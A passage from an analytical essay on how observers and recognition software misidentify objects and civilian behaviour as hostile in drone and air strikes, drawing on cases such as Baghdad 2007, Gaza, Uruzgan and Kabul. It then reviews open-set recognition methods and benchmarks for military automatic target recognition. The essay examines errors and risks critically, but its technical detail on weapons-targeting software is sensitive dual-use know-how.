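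It is less clear who mistook the tractor for a tank, or whether anyone did. Doak quotes Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, who translated a remark by the helicopter's operator as "Let's test on this". To Bendett, it sounded as though the crew wanted to try out their systems on an "unfortunate tractor". If so, they deliberately destroyed a farm machine, which would not be misidentification, and somebody attached the false label afterwards. But the remark is weak evidence, because Russian soldiers also use the same verb for engaging a target. The crew may have believed they had found a tank.

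In either case, people made the false claim, and none of these accounts suggests that recognition software labelled the sprayer. The video could still cause software to make the same mistake if a developer trusted the ministry's caption and added footage of the sprayer to the training images for "Leopard 2".

### Cameras taken for weapons

On 12 July 2007, US Apache helicopters fired on a group of men in the New Baghdad district of Baghdad. They killed Namir Noor-Eldeen, a 22-year-old photographer for Reuters, and Saeed Chmagh, his driver and camera assistant. Refworld's *Journalists Killed in 2007* (2008) cites a preliminary Iraqi police report that eleven people died, including the two men.

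US officials cited by the news site NewsOne said the helicopters had come to help ground troops under fire from small arms and rocket-propelled grenades (RPGs). The pilots saw men with what looked like AK-47 rifles over their shoulders and at least one RPG launcher. NewsOne reports that a military investigation later concluded that the pilots had mistaken a long camera lens for the launcher and a camera for an AK-47.

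That summary leaves out the real weapons the investigators said they found. The US Army's *Investigation into Civilian Casualties Resulting from an Engagement on 12 July 2007* (2010) contains labelled stills from an Apache's gun camera. In one, the investigators marked an RPG and an AKM, a rifle of the AK-47 family. In another, taken about half a minute later, a man peers round the corner of a wall, holding an object labelled "probable telephoto lens". Four seconds later he is filming a US Army vehicle. The file also has photographs, taken by soldiers during a search of the site, of an AK-47, an RPG-7 and a Canon digital camera.

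If those labels are right, the group included both armed men and journalists, and the crews were right about some objects and wrong about others. The labels come from the army whose helicopters had fired, but even with a still image and plenty of time, the investigators called the lens only "probable". The wall hid most of the photographer, and all that showed was a man at a corner pointing something long towards American troops. Anyone who had just seen a launcher would expect to see it again. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the internal investigation cleared the crews of breaking the laws of war or the army's rules of engagement.

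The investigating officer recommended that journalists in the area be encouraged or required to wear identifying vests. Nine months later, on 16 April 2008, Fadel Shana, a 24-year-old Reuters cameraman, was wearing such a vest while filming an Israeli tank from 1.4 kilometres away in the Gaza Strip. The tank fired a shell that scattered metal darts, killing him and eight other civilians between 12 and 20 years old.

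*Israeli army decision endangers journalists in Gaza* (2008), an article by a former Reuters bureau chief for the Committee to Protect Journalists, quotes the Israeli military's explanation that the tank crew had seen people fix a large black object to a tripod and point it at the tank, and that the commander thought it might be an anti-tank missile or a mortar. The crew said they had noticed no markings, although Shana's blue body armour carried the word "Press" and his car was also marked. The crew were on heightened alert because, earlier that day, a rocket-propelled grenade had hit another tank some miles away and three Israeli soldiers had died in a separate incident.

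Distance may explain why the crew did not read the vest, but it does not explain well why they mistook the camera for a weapon. With the example camera, each pixel at 1.4 kilometres would cover about 13 centimetres, too coarse for lettering on a man's chest. The tank's sights were probably much better. Shana was more than six feet tall and had set up his camera at head height. According to the CPJ article, that is over twice the height of an anti-tank weapon on a tripod, which a soldier fires while sitting or lying down. A difference of 90 centimetres would be about seven pixels even in the example image. He also stood in the open and filmed for four minutes before the tank fired. The article is openly critical of the Israeli army, but the four-minute figure comes from the army's own inquiry.

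The crew fired without claiming to have recognised a weapon. In a passage quoted in a record held by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, the army's chief lawyer wrote that they were "unable to determine the nature of the object" and could not positively identify it as a missile, a mortar or a camera, but he found that they had acted reasonably. Their judgement was equivalent to the label "unknown" that an open-set recogniser can give. Such a recogniser would therefore protect a cameraman only if soldiers treat "unknown" as a reason to keep looking. If they treat it as a possible threat, it may be as dangerous for him as the label "missile".

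### Oxygen cylinders taken for rockets

On 29 December 2008 a missile from an Israeli drone hit a flatbed truck outside a metal workshop in the Gaza Strip. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) announced the same day that they had struck a Hamas vehicle carrying dozens of Grad rockets, and released a video of men loading long cylinders onto the truck.

Two days later, the truck's owner gave a different account to B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights group. In *Testimony* (Samur, 2008), he said a bomb had destroyed the house next to his workshop and damaged the shop. He was afraid of thieves, so his sons, relatives and neighbours were moving his equipment. They had loaded tools, welding rods and cooking gas, then three of the shop's six oxygen cylinders. He watched from across the road because the dust made it hard for him to breathe. His son 'Imad, who was arranging the load, was among the dead.

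Investigators later measured the cylinders at 1.62 metres long, according to Human Rights Watch's *Precisely Wrong* (2009), compared with 2.87 metres for a Grad rocket. A Grad lying across the truck would have stuck out at the sides, and the two cylinders visible in the video are clearly shorter than a Grad. There was also no secondary explosion, although even a Grad without a warhead contains enough propellant to destroy a truck.

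Seen side-on at 1,000 metres, a cylinder would appear about 18 pixels long in the example camera's image and a Grad about 31, so resolution was not the main problem. The truck and several men in the picture could have served as a scale for estimating the objects' real length. Human Rights Watch says the drone had the truck in view for more than two minutes and that its operator could have asked a superior for advice. The absence of an explosion, however, was evidence available only after the strike.

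In April 2009 the IDF accepted that the cargo had been oxygen tanks, which it described as "similar in appearance to Grad Missiles". It said it had convincing intelligence of a rocket shipment from a known Hamas manufacturing site to a known launching site. The operators therefore expected rockets before anyone examined the cylinders, which may also explain why three cylinders were taken for "dozens" of rockets.

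The IDF and Human Rights Watch still disagree about who was killed. The IDF said it had killed four Hamas operatives and four uninvolved civilians. Human Rights Watch counted nine dead, all civilians, and found none of their names on a Hamas list of dead fighters, although the list may be incomplete. The Jerusalem Post reported at the time that the IDF questioned the validity of the whole Human Rights Watch report. But the IDF had already conceded that the cargo was misidentified, so that error is unusually well established.

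The IDF also found that Hamas would probably have used the gas cylinders to make rockets, according to a copy of its findings in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Cast Lead*. Human Rights Watch responds that the IDF suggested this only after its first explanation had failed, and that a possible later use does not make a welder's cylinder a military objective. A detector with a class for gas cylinders might have avoided the initial misidentification, but it could not have determined whether their possible use in rockets made them a military objective.

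### Weapons that were not there

Longer observation doesn't always correct a mistake. On 7 December 2016 the US-led coalition against the Islamic State killed at least seven civilians in Raqqa, Syria, after concluding that they were carrying weapons and wearing tactical vests, which hold ammunition and other gear. Airwars, which reviewed the declassified US assessment, reports that the coalition had watched the building for six hours.

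The Raqqa case shows that the length of observation is a poor measure of how reliable a label is. Six hours of video at 30 frames a second is 648,000 frames, but if the people are too far away or the angle is poor, every frame lacks the same detail and more frames add little. A long recording can still help when people turn round, put things down or use them. Airwars does not say what the people in Raqqa were carrying or how clear the picture was, so we cannot tell from this case whether the sensor or the observers' judgement contributed more to the error.

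A case from Ramadi, Iraq, suggests that the screen used to view footage can matter as much as the camera. On 12 November 2015, people assessing a target saw someone dragging what they described as "an unknown heavy object". The object was a child, who died in the strike. When officials later reviewed the footage on a 62-inch high-definition television, they could see that the object was a person, possibly of smaller stature. However, an allegation of civilian harm had prompted the review, so the reviewers knew what to look for.

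Azmat Khan, an investigative reporter who obtained more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's civilian casualty reports, told WNYC's *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths* that the leading reason for misidentification was confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret what one sees as support for what one already believes. In what seems to be a hypothetical example, she said that a man with a shovel may look like a man with an RPG if he is near a building that observers think is a weapons factory. The programme also quotes her reporting on a real case, in which a man described as having "a weapon on his left shoulder" had no weapon.

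An observer in effect decides how much evidence he needs before he calls something a weapon. After a warning about fighters he needs less, so he will spot more real launchers and also mistake more shovels for launchers. It is reasonable to require somewhat less evidence where weapons are more likely, such as near a weapons factory. But observers risk counting the warning twice, once when they choose whom to watch and again when they treat an ambiguous shape as independent confirmation.

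A detector that scores one image at a time does not take the tip as input, so it cannot make this particular mistake. It could be a useful check in a case like Raqqa. But people choose its threshold, and if they lower it because they expect an attack, they recreate part of the problem. The detector also cannot label an object as a shovel or a camera if its class library lacks those entries.

### What a school's gun detector shows

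In October 2025, gun-detection software at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a crisp packet as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the teenager who had been holding it. The software made the initial error in this case, whereas people made the judgements in Baghdad, Gaza, Ramadi and Raqqa, according to the accounts of those incidents.

Calculating a false-alarm rate requires counting both the harmless objects that the cameras recorded and those that the software flagged, so one false alarm is not enough. Even a correct rate can be misleading. If nobody brings a gun to the school that year, every alarm is false, including when the software flags only one harmless object in 50,000.

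The Baltimore County example suggests that lookalikes remain a problem even when the camera is close. A typical corridor camera might have a 90-degree field of view and produce an image 1,920 pixels wide. At 10 metres each pixel would cover about 1 centimetre, so a 20-centimetre crisp packet would be about 19 pixels long, and a 90-centimetre rifle about 86 pixels long and 5 wide. The same rifle was 10 pixels long and half a pixel wide in the drone's image at 1,000 metres. The equipment in Baltimore County may have been different, but the software produced the wrong label even though a school camera normally captures much more detail than the drone would at that distance.

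The school case is a much poorer guide to how often a drone would make such mistakes. A corridor camera usually films people from the side or slightly above, in visible light, and the weapon is often a handgun. A military drone may use a thermal camera to film people from directly overhead as they carry long tools, in a place where some of their neighbours carry rifles. Developers would train the two detectors on different images, so good results in a school would not show that a drone's software was reliable. Poor results would not show that it was unreliable either, because a drone can circle, zoom in or wait, while most corridor cameras cannot move.

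A useful test for drones would use aerial footage of people carrying rifles, rakes, shovels, tripods and gas cylinders, filmed from several heights in both visible light and infrared. The results would include how many real weapons the software found and how many harmless objects it mistook for weapons. If the test included only weapons, a detector could label everything long and thin a rifle and still get a perfect score.

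## Ordinary behaviour taken for hostile action

Soldiers in Afghanistan shot civilians who were digging irrigation ditches because they assumed the civilians were burying bombs, according to *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017), a study based on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers. A detector that never mistook a tool for a weapon would not prevent this kind of error, because the soldiers recognised the digging but misjudged its purpose.

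### From positions to an activity

Digging, loading and gathering take time, so an observer or a program has to follow them through many frames. Software starts with an object's track and calculates speed from it:

speed = distance between two positions ÷ time between them

Small errors in position can make a parked car seem to move. If each position may be off by 2 metres and the software compares positions one second apart, the false speed can reach about 14 kilometres an hour. With positions ten seconds apart, it is at most about 1.4 kilometres an hour, but the software may miss a short stop. Tracks also show direction, the length of stops and which objects stay close together. Loading and digging are harder to recognise, because a track shows only that somebody stayed near a car or a ditch.

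An activity template is a list of conditions that together count as a particular kind of conduct. A hypothetical template for "force preparing to attack" might require three or more vehicles that stay within 200 metres of one another for ten minutes, at night, less than 15 kilometres from friendly troops, with at least one stop where several adults get out. A program could check all these conditions without recognising any weapons. Soldiers apply similar lists, written or unwritten.

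The conditions describe movements and leave out the reasons for them, so civilians can meet them too.

| What the observer sees | Hostile activity that fits | Civilian activity that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles close together at night | A force moving up to attack | Families fleeing together |
| People hurrying to a place that a bomb has just hit | Fighters coming to help their unit | Rescuers |
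| Someone digging beside a field | Burying a bomb | Irrigating crops |
| A car speeding towards a checkpoint | A suicide attack | Taking a pregnant woman to hospital |
| Many adults gathering at one house | A meeting of fighters | A funeral |
| A man on the phone who is watching a convoy | Reporting its position | A shepherd making a call |

Civilians and fighters in the same war can behave alike because both have reasons to travel in the dark, keep together and hurry across open ground.

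Soldiers nevertheless have good reasons to use such templates. One British soldier told Gaston about a part of Iraq with 50 roadside bombs a week, and another warned that a very narrow right of self-defence would mean more dead soldiers. But using a template to decide whom to watch is much easier to defend than using it to decide whom to kill, and even experienced officers disagree about what a cue justifies. A French commander described a shepherd who was on the phone, "clearly relaying information" about a convoy. He would not have ordered his men to shoot, though he thought many other forces would have.

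### What the Pentagon's own files describe

The US military's assessments of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria contain several such errors. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) describes a case in which observers took men on motorcycles moving "in formation" for the "signature" of an imminent attack, when the men were just riding. Riders travelling at the same speed on the same road will often look like a formation, particularly if the camera has not followed them long enough to show them separating.

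In other cases, observers assumed that people converging on a fresh bomb site were fighters, when they had come to rescue the injured. Khan reports that rescuers now often wait before approaching, for fear that someone will misidentify them and strike again. The delay leaves the injured under the rubble for longer. In Afghanistan, a British journalist saw US soldiers shoot a man who was crossing a river with a yellow jerry can, because they associated such cans with home-made bombs. The man had no weapon or bomb-making materials. According to Gaston, the soldiers then asked permission to shoot whoever came to collect the body, and their superiors refused.

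According to documents that Airwars reviewed, a vehicle was struck on 11 May 2017 solely because of its speed. The strike killed two civilians, whom officials quickly recognised as children when they watched footage of the aftermath. Drivers may speed because they fear an attack as well as because they are about to carry one out, so a template that counts speed as hostile will also flag people fleeing danger.

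A family in West Mosul died on 25 February 2017 because their car roughly matched a warning. American forces had received intelligence about a car bomb in the Wadi Hajar neighbourhood, described as a dark, heavily armoured vehicle. An air-support coordinator found a car that he took to be green, with windows that seemed to be covered. He saw no armour, but positively identified both this car and a white one close behind it as car bombs. The two cars drove away from the front line and stopped at a crossroads, where the driver of the first car got out and joined some people on the pavement.

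The driver was Majid Mahmoud Ahmed. Islamic State had ordered his family to leave the neighbourhood, and he had put his wife and two children into their blue Opel Astra. His brother's family was following in the white car. Ahmed had stopped and got out to greet a friend who waved to him. This is not typical of a suicide bomber, but the observers had already reached a conclusion about the car. The strike killed seven people, including Ahmed, his wife and both children. The military's review found no evidence of a bomb. The people on the pavement were visible in the footage, but nobody mentioned them in the messages before the strike.

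Civilians fleeing on foot can look like fighters assembling. Every night for a month, about 200 villagers at Tokhar in northern Syria walked to the edge of their hamlet and sheltered in four houses, as far as possible from the fighting. A US task force concluded that fighters were gathering at three "staging areas" for a counterattack. It bombed the areas shortly before 3 a.m. on 19 July 2016 and reported killing 85 fighters. After its own investigation, the task force accepted that between 7 and 24 civilians might have died among the fighters, but Khan documented more than 120 dead villagers and found residents who said no fighters had been near the houses.

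Observers at Ramadi correctly saw someone moving something into a building, but what they described as "an unknown heavy object" was a child. They had already labelled the building a "defensive fighting position", so dragging a heavy object into it looked like preparation for combat. Their 17 minutes of grainy footage could not show whether the activity was hostile, and they relied on the label instead.

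The evidence about mourning is weaker. In January 2017 a bomb killed eleven people outside a house in West Mosul where relatives had gathered after the death of Colonel Aziz Ahmed Aziz Sanjari. More than a dozen of them were sitting in the sun and could hear a drone. Khan does not establish why the house was a target, so the gathering may have had nothing to do with the strike. The reviewers, however, knew little about local mourning. An officer searched the records for strikes near the closest cemetery, found none and closed the case, though Muslims rarely hold funerals at cemeteries and the family had gathered at home.

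### The convoy in Uruzgan

At 3 a.m. on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team landed with 30 Afghan soldiers and police outside Kohd, a village in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, to look for a Taliban explosives factory. The village was deserted, and intercepted radio messages called on fighters to prepare an attack. A few miles north, the crew of an AC-130 gunship noticed three vehicles driving towards the village. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) analyses the next four hours using two military investigations and the official transcript, which Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published as *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*.

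The initial suspicion was reasonable because the troops expected an attack and, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, the vehicles came within three and a half miles of them and were getting closer. But the only link between the vehicles and the radio messages was that both were in the same area. Even so, about a minute after the gunship reported the vehicles, the controller who coordinated aircraft from the ground said "those vehicles are bad" and that his side would have to work on getting enough evidence to attack.

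The gunship's camera was not good enough to show whether the passengers had weapons, so its crew asked a Predator drone crew in Nevada for help. Image analysts in Florida watched the same video. Only about two minutes after the drone's crew began watching, its pilot reported "definite tactical movement". The table lists the main observations, in local time.

| Time | What they saw | How they interpreted it | What was really happening |
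|---|---|---|---|
| 04:54 | Three vehicles heading for the village in the dark | Taliban reinforcements | Civilians travelling together for safety |
| 05:29 | "Cold spots" on passengers' chests | Weapons hidden under clothing | Nobody had a weapon |
| 05:37 | At least one child beside a vehicle, according to the analysts | The crew doubted it and suggested a teenager | There were children in the group |
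| 05:40 | A scuffle | Possible use of human shields | Cause unknown, but there were no fighters to shield |
| About 06:17 | The passengers got out and prayed | Typical Taliban behaviour | Morning prayer |
| About 06:30 | Objects that looked like rifles | Two confirmed weapons | Nobody had a weapon |
| 06:40 | The vehicles turned west, away from the troops | The road forced them to, and later a flanking manoeuvre | They were continuing their journey |
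| 07:38 | Two "possible children" | "Adolescents", who would be just as dangerous with a weapon | Children |

At 08:46 two helicopters destroyed all three vehicles, which had turned away from the troops more than two hours earlier and were at least 12 kilometres from them. The US investigations counted 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the victims' villages named 23. The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban have persecuted, on their way to Kandahar. They had chosen to travel in a group and in darkness because the route crossed Taliban territory, and these precautions made them look like Taliban fighters.

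The rules of engagement allowed the strike as self-defence against "hostile intent", meaning a threat of imminent force. Holder finds that in practice the crew and the controller looked for weapons, men of military age and tactical manoeuvring. These signs worked like an activity template, which was very loose because under the US definition imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Without a time limit, even vehicles driving away could count as an imminent threat as long as they might turn back.

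Holder argues that the Americans were so busy establishing that a strike would be permissible that they never asked who the passengers were. The available transcript supports him. When the controller and the pilot discussed the turn to the west, they considered only that fighters were outflanking the troops or leaving. But the transcript omits conversations the drone crew could not hear, such as those between the controller and the commander beside him who authorised the strike. Holder also accepts that a single case cannot show how common this reasoning is.

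The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) says that Major General Timothy McHale, who led the official investigation, similarly found that the drone crew "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything but an attacking force. CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths* reports that he also blamed flawed analysis by NATO commanders. Six officers were punished, although McHale found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement.

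Better equipment made little difference here. The drone had a better camera than the gunship, and the analysts reported a child less than half an hour after the drone arrived. The crew received that report, the most important piece of contrary evidence, in time, but persuaded themselves to discount it.

### The car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021 a US strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine members of his family. American officials first said the strike had destroyed a vehicle full of bombs. Airwars draws on 66 partly redacted pages of the military's investigation, which are less complete than the Uruzgan transcript but show how observers interpreted what Ahmadi did that day.

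The people watching Ahmadi treated his driving around the city as a sign that he was a militant, though he had errands in several districts. An official told the investigators that Ahmadi had loaded the car "carefully" and "gingerly", and that this had contributed to the decision to strike. The New York Times later found that loading the car this way was normal for him at work, where he collected water to help with aid distribution. Full water containers are heavy, and lowering one gently into a car can look much like handling explosives.

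After the missile hit, a service member said "the explosions were massive", and the military initially took this as confirmation that the car had carried munitions. Officials later concluded that a propane or gas tank had probably caused the second blast. The driving and loading also turned out to have innocent explanations.

The blast could not have influenced the decision to strike, but such evidence can hide an error afterwards. If a force treats every secondary explosion as proof that it hit a bomb, it will mistake household gas explosions for bombs and record some mistaken strikes as successes.

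### How an early label changes later evidence

Both cases involved confirmation bias. Captain Bill Urban, a US military spokesman quoted by Khan, acknowledged that such bias was "a real concern" and cited the Kabul strike as an example. Each official who handles a target can strengthen the bias. A military source told Khan, as she recounted on Democracy Now!, that after a site has passed through several stages of vetting as a target, officials find it very hard to "unsee" it. In March 2016 the US-led coalition was watching what it believed to be a chemical weapons site in West Mosul. All the reviewers saw ten children near it. An official from USAID, the US government's aid agency, thought the children might live there, but the military continued to classify them as "transients" passing through. It struck at night to avoid them, killing at least 21 members of one family.

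Before a strike near Raqqa on 20 November 2016, a task force assessed white bags in a walled compound as ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of explosives, because it had received a report of an explosives factory. It hit a truck that had left the compound and returned, and took flashes after the impact for secondary explosions. It then got approval to bomb three buildings, based on the bags and the flashes from the first strike. The military's later review found no ammonium nitrate, and concluded that the flashes were reflections from a nearby building and that the factory was more likely a cotton gin.

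Observers can reasonably take a warning into account, but they should not count it twice. A likelihood ratio can expose this mistake. It measures how strongly a cue suggests an attack by dividing the share of attackers who show the cue by the share of civilians who do. If 70 per cent of attackers near a village drive towards it, compared with 50 per cent of civilians, driving towards it has a ratio of 1.4 and is weak evidence of an attack. The remaining 30 per cent of attackers and 50 per cent of civilians drive away, so driving away has a ratio of 0.6 and is evidence against an attack. In Uruzgan, the observers interpreted the approach as an attack and the departure as flanking, but no percentages could make both directions evidence of hostility.

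Tracking software can make a similar error if it stores the label "hostile" for a vehicle and uses that label as an input when it classifies what the passengers do next. Suppose the vehicle starts with an even chance of being hostile, and the software then sees four ambiguous actions, each equally likely whether or not the vehicle is hostile. Each action has a true likelihood ratio of 1, so the chance should stay at 50 per cent. If the stored label raises each ratio to 1.5, the odds become 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 to 1, or about 5 to 1. The chance rises to 84 per cent only because the software has counted the original label again with each action.

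An early label can also mislead by keeping the camera on one group. Suppose a hypothetical detector has a 1 per cent chance of falsely reporting a weapon in any minute, and the minutes are independent. The chance of at least one false report is 1 per cent for a group watched for one minute, but 1 − 0.99^240, or 91 per cent, for a group watched for four hours. Someone who compares the two groups without accounting for viewing time would wrongly conclude that the group watched for longer is more dangerous.

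### Three cues with one innocent cause

Several suspicious signs that may mean little individually are convincing together if they are independent. Observers often make this argument, but it can be badly wrong if the signs have the same innocent cause. In Uruzgan, fear of the Taliban led the passengers to travel both at night and in a group. In Kabul, Ahmadi's job explained both his trips around the city and his careful loading.

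In an invented example, observers see 1,000 groups of vehicles, of which 100 are attack forces and 900 are civilian. The base rate, or share of attackers before any cue is considered, is therefore 10 per cent. The three cues are travelling at night, keeping the vehicles close together and avoiding the main road. Each cue appears in 80 per cent of attack forces and 20 per cent of civilian groups, so each has a likelihood ratio of 4.

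An analyst who treats the cues as independent multiplies the shares. About 51 of the 100 attack forces should then show all three cues (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512), as should about 7 of the 900 civilian groups (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). Of the 58 groups with all three cues, 51 would be hostile, so the analyst concludes that such a group has an 88 per cent chance of being hostile.

But suppose that 20 per cent of the civilian groups are families afraid of an armed group on the main road. That fear makes them all travel at night, stay close together and take side roads, while the other civilians do none of these things. Now 180 civilian groups show all three cues. Each cue still appears in exactly 20 per cent of civilian groups, so testing one cue at a time would not reveal the problem.

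| Assumption | Attack forces with all three cues | Civilian groups with all three cues | Chance that such a group is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cues are independent in both | 51 | 7 | 88% |
| The cues share one cause among civilians | 51 | 180 | 22% |
| The cues share one cause in both | 80 | 180 | 31% |

In the second row, nearly four out of five groups that match the template are families. The third row assumes that attackers also show either all three cues or none, for instance because they all follow the same orders. The resulting 31 per cent is the same as for a single cue, so the second and third cues add no information.

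Real cues will usually fall between full independence and a single cause, and a higher base rate would raise all three percentages. Studying more videos of attacks cannot help the analyst choose the right row, because the rows differ most in how often civilians show all three cues together. To learn that before the Uruzgan strike, somebody would have had to count how often Hazara families drove through Taliban territory at night and in groups.

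## Whether a system can notice or describe what it was not trained on

An operator has little reason to question a tractor that the software has labelled "truck", but the label "unknown" would prompt a second look. Researchers have several methods for producing that label, all of which measure how badly an object fits the classes in the system's library. These methods can work well on a vehicle that is missing from the library. A tank under tow is harder to flag, because every object in the scene may be in the library.

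### Four ways to answer "unknown"

The simplest method labels an object "unknown" when its highest softmax score falls below a threshold. In the invented five-class example, the tractor scored 0.52 for "truck", so a threshold of 0.6 would change its label to "unknown". But the score was that low partly because "carrier" received 0.26. If the developers removed the carrier class and nothing else changed, the same picture would score about 0.7 for "truck" and keep that label. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, warn that a threshold can also reject unusual members of a known class. A tank under a net, for example, might be labeled "unknown".

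The raw scores contain information that softmax discards. If the highest raw score must be at least 2, a tractor that scores 0.1 becomes "unknown", even though softmax still gives it 0.52. The tractor that scored 3.1 still passes as a truck. A related measure, energy, is the negative logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by. It is about −3.8 for the tractor that scored 3.1 and −0.8 for the one that scored 0.1. *OSAD* (Xiao, Li and Wang, 2024) cites earlier work that found unknown objects tend to have higher energy.

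Another approach compares the object with stored examples. Before a network computes its raw scores, it converts the image into a list of numbers called features. Developers can store the average features of each class and measure how far a new object is from them. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) uses this rule:

cut-off for a class = average distance of its own examples + 3 × standard deviation of those distances

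If the truck examples have an average distance of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the cut-off is 3.5. The system would label a tractor at a distance of 5.0 "unknown", but it would label one at 3.0 a truck. The method gives less weight to features that vary widely within a class, so adding muddy, loaded and armoured trucks to the training set may shrink the tractor's distance until the system labels it a truck. The paper applies the rule to the radio signals of drones, not to pictures, but the rule works for any features. The system also collects the objects it rejects and looks for clusters that could become new classes. Tractors might form such a cluster, though a person would still have to name it.

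OpenMax, which Bendale helped to develop, combines distances with scores. It fits a curve to the distances of the training examples furthest from their class average, using a branch of statistics for rare extremes. The curve gives a probability that the system should reject the object, as the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes. OpenMax then moves a corresponding part of the raw score to an extra "unknown" class before it applies softmax.

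Suppose a simplified version adjusts only the top class and estimates an 80 per cent probability that the tractor is not a truck. It lowers the raw score for "truck" from 3.1 to 0.62 and assigns the other 2.48 to "unknown". After softmax, "unknown" has the highest probability, at 0.35 against 0.32 for "carrier". If the estimate had been 70 per cent, "carrier" would have ranked highest, and the tractor's label would have changed from army truck to armoured carrier. The full method reduces this risk by adjusting several of the top classes.

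All four methods need a bounding box from the detector. If the detector learned during training to treat tractors as background, it gives them no box for a tractor.

### How well the methods reject unlisted vehicles

Researchers usually report a measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the method scores a randomly chosen known object as more familiar than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100. AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a system in use has only one. A second measure, false positives at 95 per cent true positives, is closer to practice. Developers set the threshold so that the system accepts 95 per cent of the real targets, then measure the share of unknown objects that it also accepts.

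Safaei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they believed they were the first to study open-set recognition for military target recognition. They gave each class its own yes-or-no classifier, and treated an image as unknown if the classifier for the best-matching class returned less than 0.9. The table compares their method's AUROC with those of three of the methods above.

| Method | Visible, 1,000 m | Visible, 3,000 m | Thermal, 1,000 m | Thermal, 3,000 m |
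|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | 96.1 | 89.7 | 94.3 | 86.1 |
| Highest raw score | 95.7 | 87.7 | 94.6 | 83.7 |
| OpenMax | 94.7 | 91.6 | 93.9 | 87.0 |
| Safaei and colleagues | 98.6 | 92.0 | 96.3 | 87.5 |

Every method got worse with distance. Raw scores did not consistently beat softmax, even though they contain more information. At 3,000 metres the results varied by about 5 to 10 points depending on which classes were unknown, so the small differences between methods mean little. The researchers also had the software choose between five known classes and "unknown". In visible light at 3,000 metres, their method was right 81.2 per cent of the time and OpenMax 81.8 per cent, so both were wrong roughly one time in five.

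This test treated three of the eight vehicle classes, drawn at random, as unknown. Only the pickup and the sport vehicle are civilian, and 36 per cent of possible draws contain neither. The test therefore measured mainly whether software trained on some military vehicles can reject others as unknown. It also used the correct boxes from the data set to cut out each vehicle, so the software never had to find one.

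Radar studies mostly use MSTAR, a public set of synthetic aperture radar images of ten ground vehicles. This type of radar builds a picture from echoes and works in darkness and through cloud. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) treated the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 as known and the other seven vehicles as unknown. O-SAR, an older method it tested, accepted 94.4 per cent of the known vehicles as known, along with 3.4 per cent of the unknown ones. If O-SAR treated civilian machines the same way as the unknown vehicles, it would accept 34 of every 1,000 as targets. On the same assumption, the paper's own method would accept 4, and OpenMax would accept 207 while missing a quarter of the real targets.

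Those numbers may greatly overstate how well a system would do on farm machinery. The seven unknowns are five armoured or artillery vehicles, an army truck (the ZIL-131) and the D7, which is the closest of them to a civilian machine. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes the D7 as "a tracked medium tractor bulldozer". *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual test images, of which 274 show the bulldozer and 1,564 show the other six vehicles. An error rate of 3.4 per cent across these images means about 62 mistakes. Anywhere from none to all of those mistakes could involve the bulldozer, so its own error rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 23 per cent.

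The data set is also easy. According to Xiao and Li's team, ordinary networks already reach up to 99 per cent accuracy on it when no class is unknown, so the team had to cut the number of training images to show any improvement. Results get worse when conditions change. In an experiment with six known classes, Wang and colleagues' method accepted 0.39 per cent of unknown vehicles as known under standard conditions, and 7.99 per cent with the same software and kinds of vehicle when the radar's downward angle differed more from the angle used in training.

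Their training method may also favour such tests, because it repeatedly hides some of the known classes and trains the network to reject them. The hidden classes are military vehicles, so the network is not guaranteed to reject a combine harvester equally well.

Finding an object of an unknown type is harder than declining to assign it to a known class once it has been found. Xiao and colleagues withheld some types of aircraft from a detector for radar images. Their method, OSAD, uses position and shape to propose boxes around unlabelled objects, then compares each object with a stored prototype of every known class. Performance on the unknown aircraft rose from 0 to 18.36 on a scale to 100 that penalises both missed objects and false boxes. This is progress but still far from reliable, and the unknown aircraft had wings and a fuselage like the known ones, whereas a tractor has less in common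 with a tank.

Suitable data remains scarce. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the radar field, calls the narrow range of target classes in current data sets a critical limitation and still lists open-set recognition as a direction for research.

### Familiar objects in an unfamiliar relation

Suppose the developers add "tractor" to the library and the system learns it perfectly. When a tractor tows a tank past the camera, both vehicles fit their classes, and all four methods correctly accept them. If those are the only kinds of object around, Scheirer and colleagues' formula gives an openness of zero, because it counts classes. The scene may still be unlike anything in the training set, because one vehicle is pulling the other.

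None of the tests above could have measured this. Safaei and colleagues cut out each vehicle and presented it alone, and each MSTAR image shows a single vehicle. A system could get a perfect score on both tests and still output the same two labels for a tank being towed by a tractor and a tank driving behind one.

Adding training images helps less with relations between objects than with a missing class. A library of 20 classes contains 190 pairs of different classes. If each pair can be in five relations, such as towing, carrying, following, hiding and standing beside, there are 950 combinations, without counting which vehicle tows which. Developers can collect thousands of images of each class, but they will have few or none of most combinations.

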